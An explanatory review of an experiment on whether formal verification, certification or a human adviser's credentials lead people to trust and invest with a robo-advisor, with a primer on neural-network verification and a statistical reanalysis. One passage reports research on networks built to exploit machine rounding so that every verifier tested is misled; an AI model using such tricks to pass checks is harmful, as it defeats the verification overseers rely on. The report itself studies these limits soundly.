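# Formal proofs, professional credentials and external audits: which assurance leads people to trust and delegate to an AI or human adviser

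## What a proof, a credential and an audit each guarantee

An assurance is information offered to a user as a reason to believe that an adviser is fit for its task. People who take advice about money, health or law can rarely check it themselves, so they rely on assurances from others. A human professional can show a credential, a qualification that represents training and examination to a recognised standard. A company can invite an external audit, an examination by a party independent of the provider. A certifying body can issue a certification, a statement that a product, process or person meets set criteria. Software can also be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement for every input the proof covers. Users mostly see these assurances as a trust seal or label, a small mark on a web page with a line or two of text beside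 it.

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment about a client who has inherited €100,000 and wants an online bank to help invest it. The bank may assign a human employee or a robo-advisor, which is software that asks clients about their finances and preferences and then manages a portfolio for them. The bank tells the client what each assurance covers and what it does not. The certified robo-advisor has passed a test by TÜV, a German agency best known for checking cars. The bank says that this robo-advisor meets the necessary standards and follows appropriate processes, but that the certificate does not ensure that it functions correctly. For the verified robo-advisor, the bank promises correct results but makes no promise about standards or processes. The human adviser trained to the standards of the Chamber of Industry and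 Commerce and has passed an external audit, but the bank does not promise that the advice is correct.

Tausch and colleagues rank the robo-advisors' assurances, with certification above no assurance and verification above certification. But the disclaimers suggest that the two cover different things, so a client who chooses verification over certification gains a guarantee about outputs and loses one about procedures.

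### From a sentence to a proof

Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. For some programs this is easy to write. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small program always stops and returns the factorial of its input, and mathematics supplies a definition of "factorial" to check the program against. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody has such a definition for recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, which is why people train neural networks for these tasks. Good investment advice has no such definition either. Developers can, however, define single properties. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of fairness, which requires that a network assigning credit or jobs not take sensitive features into account.

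For the robo-advisor, one such property is "every risk-averse client gets a low-risk portfolio". As a formula:

∀x ∈ X: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

- x is one client's complete set of answers, coded as numbers.
- X is the set of all answers that the questionnaire accepts. The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ∈ means "in", so the requirement extends to every member of X, including combinations that no client has ever entered.
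- RiskAverse(x) is a condition on the answers, for instance "stated risk tolerance is at most 3 out of 10".
- f is the function that the robo-advisor computes, so f(x) is the portfolio it recommends to that client.
- LowRisk(f(x)) is a condition on the portfolio, for instance "at most 20% in shares and cryptocurrencies".
- The arrow means "if … then". A client who is not risk-averse satisfies the formula whatever portfolio comes out.

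The next step is to encode the system itself as logic. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each node multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and, in a very common design, replaces a negative total with zero. A toy robo-advisor with a single node shows the method. The client states a risk tolerance x between 0 and 10, and the robo-advisor puts y percent of the money into shares, where y = max(0, 10x − 20). The requirement is that if x ≤ 3, then y ≤ 20.

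A solver searches for any client who would violate the requirement, without testing clients one by one. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) sets out the problem in the same form. Here, the solver looks for some x with x ≤ 3 and y > 20. The "max" splits the search into two cases. If x is at most 2, then y is 0. If x is between 2 and 3, then y is 10x − 20, which is never more than 10. Neither case allows a violation, so the requirement holds for every tolerance up to 3, including fractions. If the developers tighten the limit from 20% to 5%, the second case does allow a violation, and the solver can return x = 3, y = 10 as a counterexample, which identifies a specific client who would get the wrong portfolio.

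Each node can double the number of cases, so 300 nodes could mean 2³⁰⁰ of them, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that avoids most of this by splitting a node into cases only when it has to. The paper applies the solver to 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 such nodes, when earlier tools had managed 10 to 20. The properties it proves have the same if-then form as the robo-advisor's. For example, if another aircraft is far enough away, the network always advises that the way is clear. The paper also shows that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on the hardest cases as networks grow.

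Testing is the usual alternative. Developers run the system on a finite list of cases and compare each output with the intended one. If the questionnaire has 20 questions with five options each, it allows about 95 trillion different sets of answers, and a million tests would cover roughly one in 95 million. If the developers instead draw 1,000 past clients at random and find no violation, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar clients would get a wrong portfolio. But they cannot rule out an error on an unusual combination of answers that nobody sampled, and the 0.3% figure does not apply to clients who differ from past ones, whereas the proof covers both cases.

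### What the proof leaves open

Tausch and colleagues write that verification offers "an absolute level of reliability". That is true at most of the formula, and their own example shows that a formula can fail to match the requirement it is meant to express. They want the robo-advisor to recommend riskier portfolios only to clients who explicitly accept risk. But the second half they add to the formula above, RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x)), allows risk-seeking clients a risky portfolio without forbidding one to anybody else. A client who is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking could receive a portfolio full of cryptocurrency and the formula would still hold. The developers can close the gap by counting everyone who is not risk-seeking as risk-averse, but the solver won't detect the problem if they don't, because it only checks the system against the formula.

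Inaccurate answers from the client also weaken the guarantee, because x in the formula stands for what the client typed. Someone who has never lost money may overestimate their tolerance for losses, or may rush through the questionnaire, and the proof then guarantees a portfolio that suits those answers rather than the client. The formula also contains no prices, so a low-risk portfolio can lose money five years in a row while the proof remains valid.

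A proof about a network's mathematics may also fail to hold on the computer that runs it, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect and exploit such details of the machine they run on, and these networks misled every verifier tested. A bank would have to be malicious to deploy such a network, but milder discrepancies also arise by accident. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report inputs that broke a requirement on one machine and satisfied it on another.

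### What verifiers could prove by late 2026

That competition runs every year and gives the best picture of the field. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem", but the scores are high. In the main track, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The best tool of 2025 settled 2,575, but on fewer benchmarks, so the increase doesn't reliably measure progress. The runner-up in 2026, which two people built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

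The networks ranged from 275 to 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but size is a poor guide to what these results mean for the bank's client. The largest network classifies images, and its 18 cases concern changes to the pixels of particular pictures. Most benchmarks likewise cover a small region around a known input, whereas "every risk-averse client" covers a large part of all possible inputs. The aircraft networks, with five inputs and 13,000 parameters, are more comparable. So is a set of control tasks with two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters, whose requirements must hold everywhere within a bounded space. A proof of the robo-advisor property therefore looks realistic for a small network that reads a short questionnaire.

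A formal proof does not look realistic for an adviser built on a large language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends verification to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but tests only whether its next word stays the same under tiny changes to the input. At one size of change, 54% of cases received a guarantee. A wider safety margin removed every wrong guarantee in the paper's checks but reduced that share to 40%. Current chat models are far larger than GPT-2, and "low-risk portfolio" is much harder to define for free text than for a list of percentages.

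Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the winner had one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Conventional software and mathematics have a good remedy. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), AI models now propose proofs and a checker that uses no AI rejects the incorrect ones, so nobody has to trust the model. Neural-network verification has not reached this stage. Requiring competing tools to supply proofs of their positive verdicts is only a longer-term goal for Ladner and colleagues. For now, the claim that a network is "proven" often depends on one tool being correct.

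### What credentials, certification and audits examine

A credential covers what a person has already done. The human adviser whom Tausch and colleagues call Holger Müller trained as a banker and learned the standards of his trade. His qualification does not cover his future advice or show whether he earns more from some products than from others. However, he can notice when a client who describes herself as cautious keeps asking about cryptocurrency, whereas a proof has to start from the answers she gives.

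Certification is only as informative as its criteria. In the bank's scenario, the criteria concern standards and processes, and good processes make errors less likely but don't rule any out. A certificate also applies only to the version the certifier saw, and after a software update the client may be dealing with a different one.

An external audit does not always lead to a certificate, and when auditors examine behaviour, they usually examine a sample. Suppose an adviser gives unsuitable advice to 2% of 5,000 clients, and an auditor draws 50 files at random. The chance that all 50 are clean is about 36%. Auditors can lower that chance by drawing more files or targeting suspicious ones, but a clean report still leaves room for a fair number of badly advised clients. Auditors can also ask whether clients understand the questionnaire, or whether 20% in shares is a sensible ceiling for a cautious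 person. A proof assumes the answers to those questions, which is a reason for a bank to want both a proof and an audit.

Tausch and colleagues say the main difference between certification and verification is that certification claims certain characteristics and verification proves them. This is true for a specialist who has the network, the specification and a verifier, and can therefore run the proof again. A client can't do this, and has to take the bank's word that a proof exists, that it covers the version in use and that it concerns what the label suggests. Tausch and colleagues also expect verification to be the signal least open to misuse, because it is costly to carry out. But anyone can print a badge that reads "mathematically proven" without carrying out the proof.

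### From a seal to a decision

Psychologists call a piece of information like this badge a cue. Tausch and colleagues use a model from Schlicker and colleagues that separates actual trustworthiness, which is how well a system's properties match what a particular user needs, from perceived trustworthiness, which is the user's own estimate. Cues connect the two only if users notice them and interpret them correctly. A client who takes "proven" to mean "will make money" has noticed the cue but misread it. In the early days of online shopping, Houston and Taylor found that shoppers took a seal covering a shop's business and security practices as a sign of good products. They named this mismatch the expectation gap.

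Even a client who reads the cue correctly may not act on it. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" more broadly, for any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that affects a user's trust, and stresses that influencing trust cannot force a behaviour. The survey adopts a model that separates beliefs, intentions and behaviour, which experiments measure in different ways. Reported trust is measured by a questionnaire, for instance by asking people how far they agree, from 1 to 5, with "I can depend on the adviser". Intention to use is what people say they would do. Delegation means handing over a decision or a sum of money.

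The amount people delegate doesn't always reflect how much they trust the adviser. A client may trust the robo-advisor but hold back €60,000 for a house. Another may have doubts but hand over everything because the alternative is a savings account that loses value to inflation. Many people simply pick a round number. In a vignette study, where people respond to an imaginary situation, a participant who types "€50,000" hands over no real money, so the figure is closer to an intention than to actual delegation.

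Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the adviser is. People who trust too much hand decisions to systems that will fail them, and people who trust too little turn down help they could use. A seal that raises trust equally in good and bad advisers does not improve calibration. To test whether an assurance does, researchers need advisers whose reliability differs and is known, but many experiments vary only the label. People also need to calibrate how much they trust a single adviser for different things. The client with the verified robo-advisor has good reason to rely on it to match the portfolio to her answers, but the proof gives her no reason to expect a profit.

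### Effect sizes and non-significant results

Most experiments on assurance compare group averages. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If people who see a seal invest €56,000 on average, people who see none invest €50,000, and the standard deviation is €30,000, then d is 6,000 / 30,000 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the data are bell-shaped, a d of 0.2 means that a random person who saw the seal has about a 56% chance of investing more than a random person who saw none, compared with 50% if the seal had no effect.

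Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when one at least as large would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. A study's power is its probability of finding a significant difference when there is a real effect of a given size. Tausch and colleagues calculated that they needed 489 participants for 80% power at f = 0.15. The measure f extends d to comparisons of several groups. With two equal groups it is half of d, so 0.15 corresponds to a d of 0.3. Detecting an effect half as large with the same power takes about four times as many participants, here nearly 2,000.

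A non-significant result can mean that the assurance has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Suppose 130 people see a seal, 130 do not, and the averages differ by €4,000 with the same spread as before. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from about −€3,300 to +€11,300. These results are consistent with a seal that has no effect and with one that brings in an extra €10,000 per client. With groups of this size, a study would find a significant result little more than a third of the time if the true effect were d = 0.2. Concluding that a seal makes no worthwhile difference requires a sample large enough for the interval to exclude every difference that would matter.

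## A verified robo-advisor against a certified one and a credentialed human

Tausch and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran their experiment online from 17 December 2024 to 6 January 2025. They recruited people based in Germany through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and each participant received €3.07. The final sample had 520 people, after the researchers removed six who did not finish the questionnaire and seven who failed a control question. The average age was 35, and just over half worked full time.

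Each participant imagined being the client with the €100,000 inheritance. (The abstract says €10,000, but the scenario and answer scale both use €100,000.) The bank, called FinAid, assigned them either Holger Müller or one of three versions of a robo-advisor called FinBot: one with no assurance, one certified and one verified. Assignment was random, apart from adjustments that kept the groups similar in size and gender balance.

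Participants answered the adviser's questions about their financial experience and preferences and looked at a proposed portfolio of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. They then typed how much of the €100,000 the adviser should invest. Anything they held back would go into an account that lost value to inflation and fees. They filled in a set of questionnaires, learned how the investment had done over five imaginary years, and then answered some of the questions again.

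### What the participants read

All participants with a robo-advisor learned that FinAid had used FinBot to give advice since 2022. The other information they received depended on their group. The quotations are the paper's translations from German.

| Adviser | People | Claim | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-advisor, no assurance | 129 | None | None |
| Certified robo-advisor | 130 | It has passed an external test by TÜV and "meets the necessary standards for its work" | This "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly" |
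| Verified robo-advisor | 133 | There are "formal guarantees for its correct functioning" | This "does not ensure standards and appropriate processes" |
| Human adviser | 128 | He trained as a banker. The bank's advisers follow Chamber of Industry and Commerce standards, have passed an external audit and "meet the necessary standards for their work" | This "does not ensure that the financial advisors work correctly in general" |

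The TÜV certificate was fictional. TÜV has a department for AI but did not yet certify AI systems, and the researchers used its name because Germans know it.

The disclaimers complicate the comparison. Participants with the certified robo-advisor read that it might not function correctly, while those with the unassured one read no warning. The warning could therefore have cancelled out any trust the label added. Testing this would have required groups that saw the labels without the disclaimers.

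The portfolio may also have undermined the verified robo-advisor's selling point, that it takes the client's preferences into account. The portfolio description was the same in all four groups and apparently did not depend on the participant's answers. An attentive participant who had just told FinBot that they wanted to avoid risk might reasonably have doubted the proof on seeing a portfolio that included shares and cryptocurrencies. Across the whole sample, people who thought the portfolio riskier also trusted their adviser less (a correlation of −0.48, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none). Other factors, such as a general wariness of investing, could also explain this correlation.

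### Trust stayed flat and perceived understanding rose

The table gives the results for all four advisers before the participants learned how the investment had turned out.

| | No assurance | Certified | Verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Perceived understanding (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
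| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |
| Most common investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €80,000 | €50,000 |
| Share investing nothing | 5.4% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Tausch and colleagues predicted that people would trust the robo-advisor with no assurance least, the certified one more, and the verified one most. Average trust instead fell slightly in that order, but the differences were far from significant (p = 0.52; chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time). People also rated dependability by placing the adviser between opposites such as "unpredictable" and "predictable", and these ratings were almost identical for the three robo-advisors.

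If either the verified or the certified label raised trust in the robo-advisor in this setting, it probably did so by about a tenth of a point at most on the five-point scale, a d of little more than 0.1. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences, but its means, spreads and group sizes are enough to calculate them. Compared with the unassured robo-advisor, the 95% interval for the difference in trust is −0.34 to +0.10 points for the verified one and −0.31 to +0.11 for the certified one.

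The paper also reports a mistrust score, which averaged almost 4 out of 5 and barely differed between groups. It was highest for the human, even though the human also had the highest trust. The paper's list of questionnaires includes a scale called vigilance but none called mistrust, so the score may reflect how closely people thought they should watch their adviser. It is sensible to watch anyone who manages an inheritance, including an adviser one trusts.

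Perceived understanding was the only outcome that an assurance clearly changed. The researchers measured it with seven statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works". The average rose from 2.95 for the unassured robo-advisor to 3.30 for the verified one (p < 0.001), which is a d of about 0.5 when calculated from the published figures. The certified robo-advisor's average fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

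Tausch and colleagues take this as a sign that people understood well how to use the verified robo-advisor. But the questionnaire measures how sure people are that they understand, and nobody checked whether they were right. A participant who misread the proof as a promise of profit could score as high as one who understood it. The increase may also come from the extra reading. The unassured group read one paragraph less about its adviser than the others did, and people may feel they know a system better after reading more about it, whatever the text contains. Giving that group a filler paragraph about how FinAid developed FinBot would have shown how much of the increase came from the assurance itself.

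### Was the proof "decisive" for investment?

The paper's title raises the question of whether formal verification is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". The part about trust holds up well, at least for a label shown with a disclaimer. The experiment did not establish the part about investment, since the three robo-advisor groups did not differ significantly in how much they invested (p = 0.54). Yet the discussion section includes an explanation of why assurance might affect behaviour without affecting trust, which is based on treating the effect on behaviour as real.

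The case for "decisive" comes mostly from the medians. The median investment was €65,000 with the verified robo-advisor and €50,000 with each of the other two robo-advisors. But the median is a poor measure for these data because many people typed round numbers such as €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000. When answers cluster like this, the median can stay on one round number and then jump when a few people change their answers.

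The €15,000 gap between the medians could arise even if the two groups differed by less than one percentage point in the share of people who invested more than €50,000, half of their money. In the unassured group, the median was the 65th of 129 answers in order of size. It was €50,000, so at most 64 people (49.6%) invested more than that. In the verified group, the median was the 67th of 133 answers. It was €65,000, so at least 67 people (50.4%) invested more than €50,000. The true difference in shares may well be bigger, but it can't be calculated from the medians alone.

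Tausch and colleagues also ran a test better suited to such lumpy data. It ranks all 392 answers from the robo-advisor groups from lowest to highest and compares each group's average rank. The verified group had an average rank of 205, the certified group 197 and the unassured group 187. This is the predicted order, but the differences were again not significant (p = 0.42). These ranks imply that a random person with the verified robo-advisor had about a 55% chance of investing more than a random person with the unassured one, compared with 50% if the proof made no difference.

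The human adviser had the highest mean answer, at €59,696. The verified robo-advisor was second at €56,020, about €4,300 more than the unassured one. The standard deviation of individual answers was about €31,300, so this difference corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the same figures, runs from about −€3,300 to +€12,000.

How large would a study have to be to confirm a difference of this size? For two equal groups, a standard approximation is:

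n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

- n is the number of people needed in each group.
- 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance.
- 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%.
- d is the effect size that the researchers want to detect, here 0.14.

The result is 800 people per group, or 2,400 for the three robo-advisors. The actual groups had about 130 people each. If the true effect were as large as the observed one, an experiment with about 130 people per group would find a significant difference only about one time in five.

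An effect of this size would matter to a bank. If 10,000 clients each handed over another €4,300, the bank would manage €43 million more. The experiment does not show whether a proof has such an effect, so it is not good evidence that proof is either decisive or useless for investment.

One result in the paper supports a gap between trust and behaviour better than the medians do. Tausch and colleagues predicted people's investment from their trust, then added the level of assurance as a second predictor. With trust held constant, each step up in assurance (from none to certified, and from certified to verified) was associated with about €3,200 more invested. The paper gives a p-value of 0.271 for this, but the overall statistics it reports for the two predictions imply a p-value of about 0.07. That is still not significant, and a recalculation from rounded figures is weak evidence, but a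 larger study should test this result again.

Trust was a much better predictor, explaining 24% of the variation in investment among people with a robo-advisor. Tausch and colleagues conclude that people invest more because they trust more, but the order of the questions leaves room for doubt. According to the description of the procedure, participants chose an amount before rating their trust, and having just invested €80,000 gives someone a reason to report that they trust the adviser.

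Some of the published figures also contain errors. In the table of investments, 1.5% of the certified group invested the full €100,000, compared with 9.3% for the unassured robo-advisor, 12.8% for the verified one and 12.5% for the human. Those four percentages add up to 47 people, or 9% of the sample, but the same table gives the overall share as 11%. A missing digit would explain most of the mismatch, since 11.5% of the certified group would bring the total to 60 people, or 11.5% of the sample. Until someone checks the data, the 1.5% should not count as evidence that certification made people reluctant to invest the full amount.

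### The human adviser's lead

Tausch and colleagues report only one significant difference in investment, between the human adviser and "all AI conditions taken together". Their t-test comparing the two averages gave t(255) = −2.14, p = 0.017 and d = −0.27.

The number in brackets, 255, does not match that description. It is the degrees of freedom, which for an ordinary t-test equal the number of people minus two. Comparing the 128 people with the human to the 392 with any robo-advisor would give 518. The reported 255 matches a comparison of the human group with the unassured robo-advisor group alone (128 + 129 − 2). Some versions of the t-test produce lower degrees of freedom, but the effect size also fits this narrower comparison. The human led the unassured robo-advisor by about €8,000 (d = 0.26), and led the three robo-advisors together by only about €5,600 (d = 0.18).

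Another problem is that the p-value is one-sided, so it counts only differences in the human's favour. The paper calls the comparison exploratory and does not predict which adviser would do better, so a two-sided test is more appropriate. That gives 0.033, which is still below the usual threshold but would not be significant after a standard correction for the six possible pairings of four advisers.

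The next table estimates the main gaps in mean investment. These figures were calculated for this report from the paper's means and group sizes. They assume the same spread of €31,300 in every group because the paper gives no separate spreads for investment.

| Comparison | Gap in means | d | 95% confidence interval | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human over unassured robo-advisor | €8,000 | 0.26 | +€300 to +€15,700 | 0.04 |
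| Human over all robo-advisors | €5,600 | 0.18 | −€600 to +€11,900 | 0.08 |
| Human over certified robo-advisor | €5,200 | 0.17 | −€2,400 to +€12,900 | 0.18 |
| Human over verified robo-advisor | €3,700 | 0.12 | −€4,000 to +€11,300 | 0.34 |
| Verified over unassured robo-advisor | €4,300 | 0.14 | −€3,300 to +€12,000 | 0.26 |

So the paper's comparison, which pools all the robo-advisors, probably falls just short of statistical significance. The human's lead over the verified robo-advisor alone is even smaller and could easily be due to chance.

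The paper is inconsistent about what this means. Tausch and colleagues write in one place that it makes a difference whether the adviser is human, and in another that they find no difference in preference between human and robot, apart from slightly higher dependability for the human. The same calculation puts the human's questionnaire ratings above those of the three robo-advisors together by about 0.2 points for trust (p = 0.04) and 0.3 points for dependability (p = 0.005). Both differences are small (d between 0.2 and 0.3).

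### Human, trained and audited at the same time

Even if the human's lead is real, its cause is unclear. Holger Müller is a person, he trained as a banker, and the bank's advisers have passed an external audit, whereas the unassured FinBot has none of these advantages. These differences are confounded, meaning that any of them could explain why participants gave Müller more money.

The certified robo-advisor is the fairest comparison for Müller because the bank makes nearly the same claim about both and adds nearly the same warning. The two still differ in who set the standards and in Müller's training. Müller's lead is about €5,200, with an interval that includes zero. Any evidence the experiment offers about a preference for humans as such comes from this comparison, and it is inconclusive.

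Other research gives good reason to take the confound seriously. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, ran two experiments on whether people follow advice from a human or an algorithm, changing only how they described the two advisers. The algorithm influenced people more with one pair of descriptions, and the human influenced them more with the other. How competent each adviser seemed helped to explain the switch. They also found that in earlier studies where people preferred the human, researchers had often introduced the human as a doctor or another expert, while in studies where people preferred the algorithm, the human was often another participant in the experiment.

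On this account, a trained banker should have the largest lead over a robo-advisor people know almost nothing about, and his lead should shrink as the robo-advisor's description improves. The averages follow that order. Müller's lead is €8,000 over the unassured FinBot, €5,200 over the certified one and €3,700 over the verified one. The figures are too noisy to confirm the pattern, but it suggests that an assurance brings software closer to a credentialed human, which is a more modest role than the paper's hypotheses give it.

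Names and pictures may also matter. Hodge, Mendoza and Sinha (2021), in *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments*, found that investors were more likely to follow a human adviser with more human characteristics, but a robo-advisor with fewer. On that evidence, Müller's full name and portrait would have helped him. FinBot also had a name, though an obviously mechanical one.

The experiment did not include a human adviser with no stated training or audit, so it cannot show what a credential adds to a human adviser. With that group, researchers could compare a credentialed human with an uncredentialed one, and a certified robo-advisor with an unassured one, to see whether an assurance helps one kind of adviser more than the other.

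### After five years of gains or losses

In the last part of the experiment, half of the participants learned that their adviser had made 10% a year for five years, and the other half learned that theirs had lost 3% a year. At those rates, an investment of €55,000 would have become about €88,600 or about €47,200. Participants read that both the market and the adviser's investment strategy were reasons for the result.

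Hearing about a gain or a loss had a far larger effect than any assurance. People who heard about a gain reported much more trust than those who heard about a loss (d = 1.25). If the answers are roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the gain group would report more trust than a random person from the loss group about 81% of the time. The effect on dependability was larger still (d = 1.36), with an average of 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. The effect on mistrust was smaller (d = 0.66).

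Tausch and colleagues also predicted a backlash, in which people who had read about a certificate or a proof would feel more let down by a loss because they had come to expect more. The results do not clearly support this. The fall in trust differed between the four advisers overall (p = 0.038), but follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between any two of them. If anything, the human, who started with the most trust, seemed to lose the most. Dependability and mistrust showed no such difference. The lack of a visible backlash against the verified robo-advisor is reassuring for providers, although its label had not raised trust in the first place, so there was little added trust to lose.

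Tausch and colleagues consider the strong reaction to gains and losses a problem because they think certification, and especially verification, is more informative about an adviser's quality than investment returns, which depend on many other things. This is partly right, because a client who abandons a well-matched robo-advisor after a market fall has drawn the wrong conclusion. But participants also read that the investment strategy had been unsuccessful, and strategy is the adviser's job. Someone who trusts the adviser less after reading this is responding to relevant information that the assurance didn't cover.

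The outcome was unambiguous, everyone understands what losing money means, and participants answered the questions about trust soon afterwards. The assurances came earlier, involved an unfamiliar idea and carried a warning. People reacted much more to this particular outcome than to these particular labels, but a milder result, such as 2% a year, might have shifted trust much less.

### Why the labels may have failed to work

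Tausch and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants did not notice the assurance or did not use it. They made the information available but could not observe what participants did with it. The control question asked only who had put together and managed the portfolio, so a participant could pass it without remembering any certificate or proof. A recall question, such as "What did the bank guarantee about your adviser?", would have helped. If participants who answered it correctly trusted the verified robo-advisor no more than the rest did, inattention would be a less convincing explanation.

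Another explanation is that people noticed the proof but did not understand it. Formal verification is unfamiliar to most people, and Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that their material did not explain it at length. In the introductory paragraph, they wrote that FinBot delivers "the results it is supposed to deliver" but did not specify which results. This explanation fits the finding that people felt better informed without trusting more. But unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation, because TÜV is very familiar in Germany and its certificate did not raise trust either.

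The paper also mentions a possible ceiling, which some of the researchers had proposed after an earlier study found no effect of AI certification labels on trust. They suggested that a seal helps only while a system seems fairly untrustworthy. Average trust in the unassured FinBot was 3.16 out of 5, close to the middle of the scale, so it had plenty of room to rise. Seals could stop helping at a level of trust below 3.16, but then they would be useless for most ordinary products.

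Imaginary money is a more serious limitation, because people have less reason to study a guarantee when nothing depends on it. Real stakes could therefore make assurances more effective, but they could also make people more cautious about robo-advisors in general. A 2019 study by Ashoori and Weisz, which Tausch and colleagues cite, found more scepticism towards AI when decisions were important. Participants' strong reaction to gains and losses shows that they took the story seriously enough to respond to it, but they may not have read the bank's small print as they would with their own savings.

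Tausch and colleagues also suspect that letting people invest any amount up to €100,000 hid a real effect. They note that the smallest investments were €50 or €100 in some groups but €5,000 in the unassured group (presumably leaving aside those who invested nothing). These small investments can hardly matter, because if one person in a group of 130 types €50 instead of €5,000, the group's mean falls by only €38. The large overall spread is a difficulty, but much of it probably comes from people's differing appetite for risk, which would remain if they had to choose from a list. Researchers could reduce the noise by adjusting for each person's stated risk tolerance. If that explained half of the variation, they would need about half as many participants.

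Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals may influence behaviour unconsciously, so that people invest more without reporting more trust. They propose testing this with eye-tracking and physiological measurements. This could explain a difference between seals' effects on trust and on investment, but the first step is to establish that the difference exists, and a larger sample would be more useful for that.

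### Advice for providers and a planned follow-up

Tausch and colleagues conclude that formal verification may not be a valuable signal for ordinary users. They advise companies to pay for it only when the benefit is very clear and the companies can present the process and results in a way that users understand. They think verification is more promising as a signal to professional buyers, such as the people who choose software for a bank, who have the time and motivation to learn what a proof means. The experiment included no such buyers, so this is still an untested hypothesis.

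The first part of this advice mixes up two benefits of a proof. A proof may lead customers to trust the product more, though the experiment gives providers little reason to count on that. It also ensures that the robo-advisor will not put a cautious client into a risky portfolio, which protects clients even if they have never heard of formal verification. A bank that decides against verification because customers ignore the label would be overlooking this protection.

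More practically, they suggest that when a portfolio loses money, the provider show how other investments did over the same period and explain what happened in the economy. A client whose portfolio lost 3% a year while comparable ones lost 6% has little reason to blame the adviser. The same comparison can correct excessive trust after a good period, for example when the client's portfolio made 10% but comparable ones made 12%. The researchers did not test this suggestion, but a similar experiment easily could.

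They also announced a follow-up study with incentives that simulate real stakes, a measure of investment that allows less variation, and a longer explanation of formal verification. No results seem to have appeared by mid-2026. RC Trust, the centre that funded the experiment, profiles one of the researchers in *Dr. Magdalena Wischnewski*. The profile's publication list includes two conference papers on AI certification from April 2026 but not the follow-up. RC Trust's *Understanding AI through the human factor* (2026), which announces that Wischnewski now leads a group whose topics include trust seals for AI, does not mention it either.

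The planned changes address real weaknesses, but if all of them are made at once and participants entrust significantly more money to the verified robo-advisor, it will be hard to tell whether the incentives, the new measure or the longer, better explanation made the difference. The researchers could solve part of this problem by giving that explanation to only half of the participants. They will also need many more people. At the €3.07 per person paid in the first experiment, 2,400 participants would cost about €7,400 before fees and incentives.

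## AI trust seals and the bodies that issue them

Before the robo-advisor experiment, some of the same researchers ran a preregistered online study of whether a seal makes people trust an AI system more (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024, *In seal we trust?*). They also analysed what people expect from such a seal. The seals generally made no difference to trust, a result similar to that of the robo-advisor experiment. The team tried to make the seals plausible, and Newen (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning*, describes advising on what AI seals could realistically look like.

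That study also found that participants who trusted the institution behind the seal trusted the AI system more. Participants overall wanted verification most for an AI system, although they understood verification seals least.

### Wanting what one does not understand

According to Tausch and colleagues, people in the 2024 study rated a formal verification seal as more important than seals for transparency or training data, and considered it relevant to how well an AI system performs. A transparency seal concerns how much the provider discloses, and a training-data seal concerns the material the system learned from. Verification concerns whether the system does what it is supposed to do, which is what most users care about. This largely explains why people can value verification without knowing how a proof works.

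The everyday meaning of "verified", that somebody checked a thing and found it to be right, may also add to the demand. A person who wants a verified robo-advisor may want somebody to have checked that its advice is good, but a proof might show only that every risk-averse client gets a low-risk portfolio. Researchers could test this by explaining in plain words what a particular proof covers and then asking people to rank the seals again. If verification ranked lower, much of the original demand would have been for something the proof doesn't provide.

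Tausch and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Todd and Seay in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called designations or certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. Yet the certified robo-advisor earned no more trust than the one without assurance. People can say they want certification without having to act on it, and a survey question about seals draws their attention to seals, whereas a client looking at a portfolio is thinking about other things.

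Participants in the robo-advisor experiment felt they understood the adviser better when it was verified, which is consistent with the earlier finding that people understand verification seals poorly. They were rating their understanding of FinBot, not of the seal, and someone can feel sure that FinBot takes her preferences into account without knowing what a formal guarantee is.

### Seals compared with explanations

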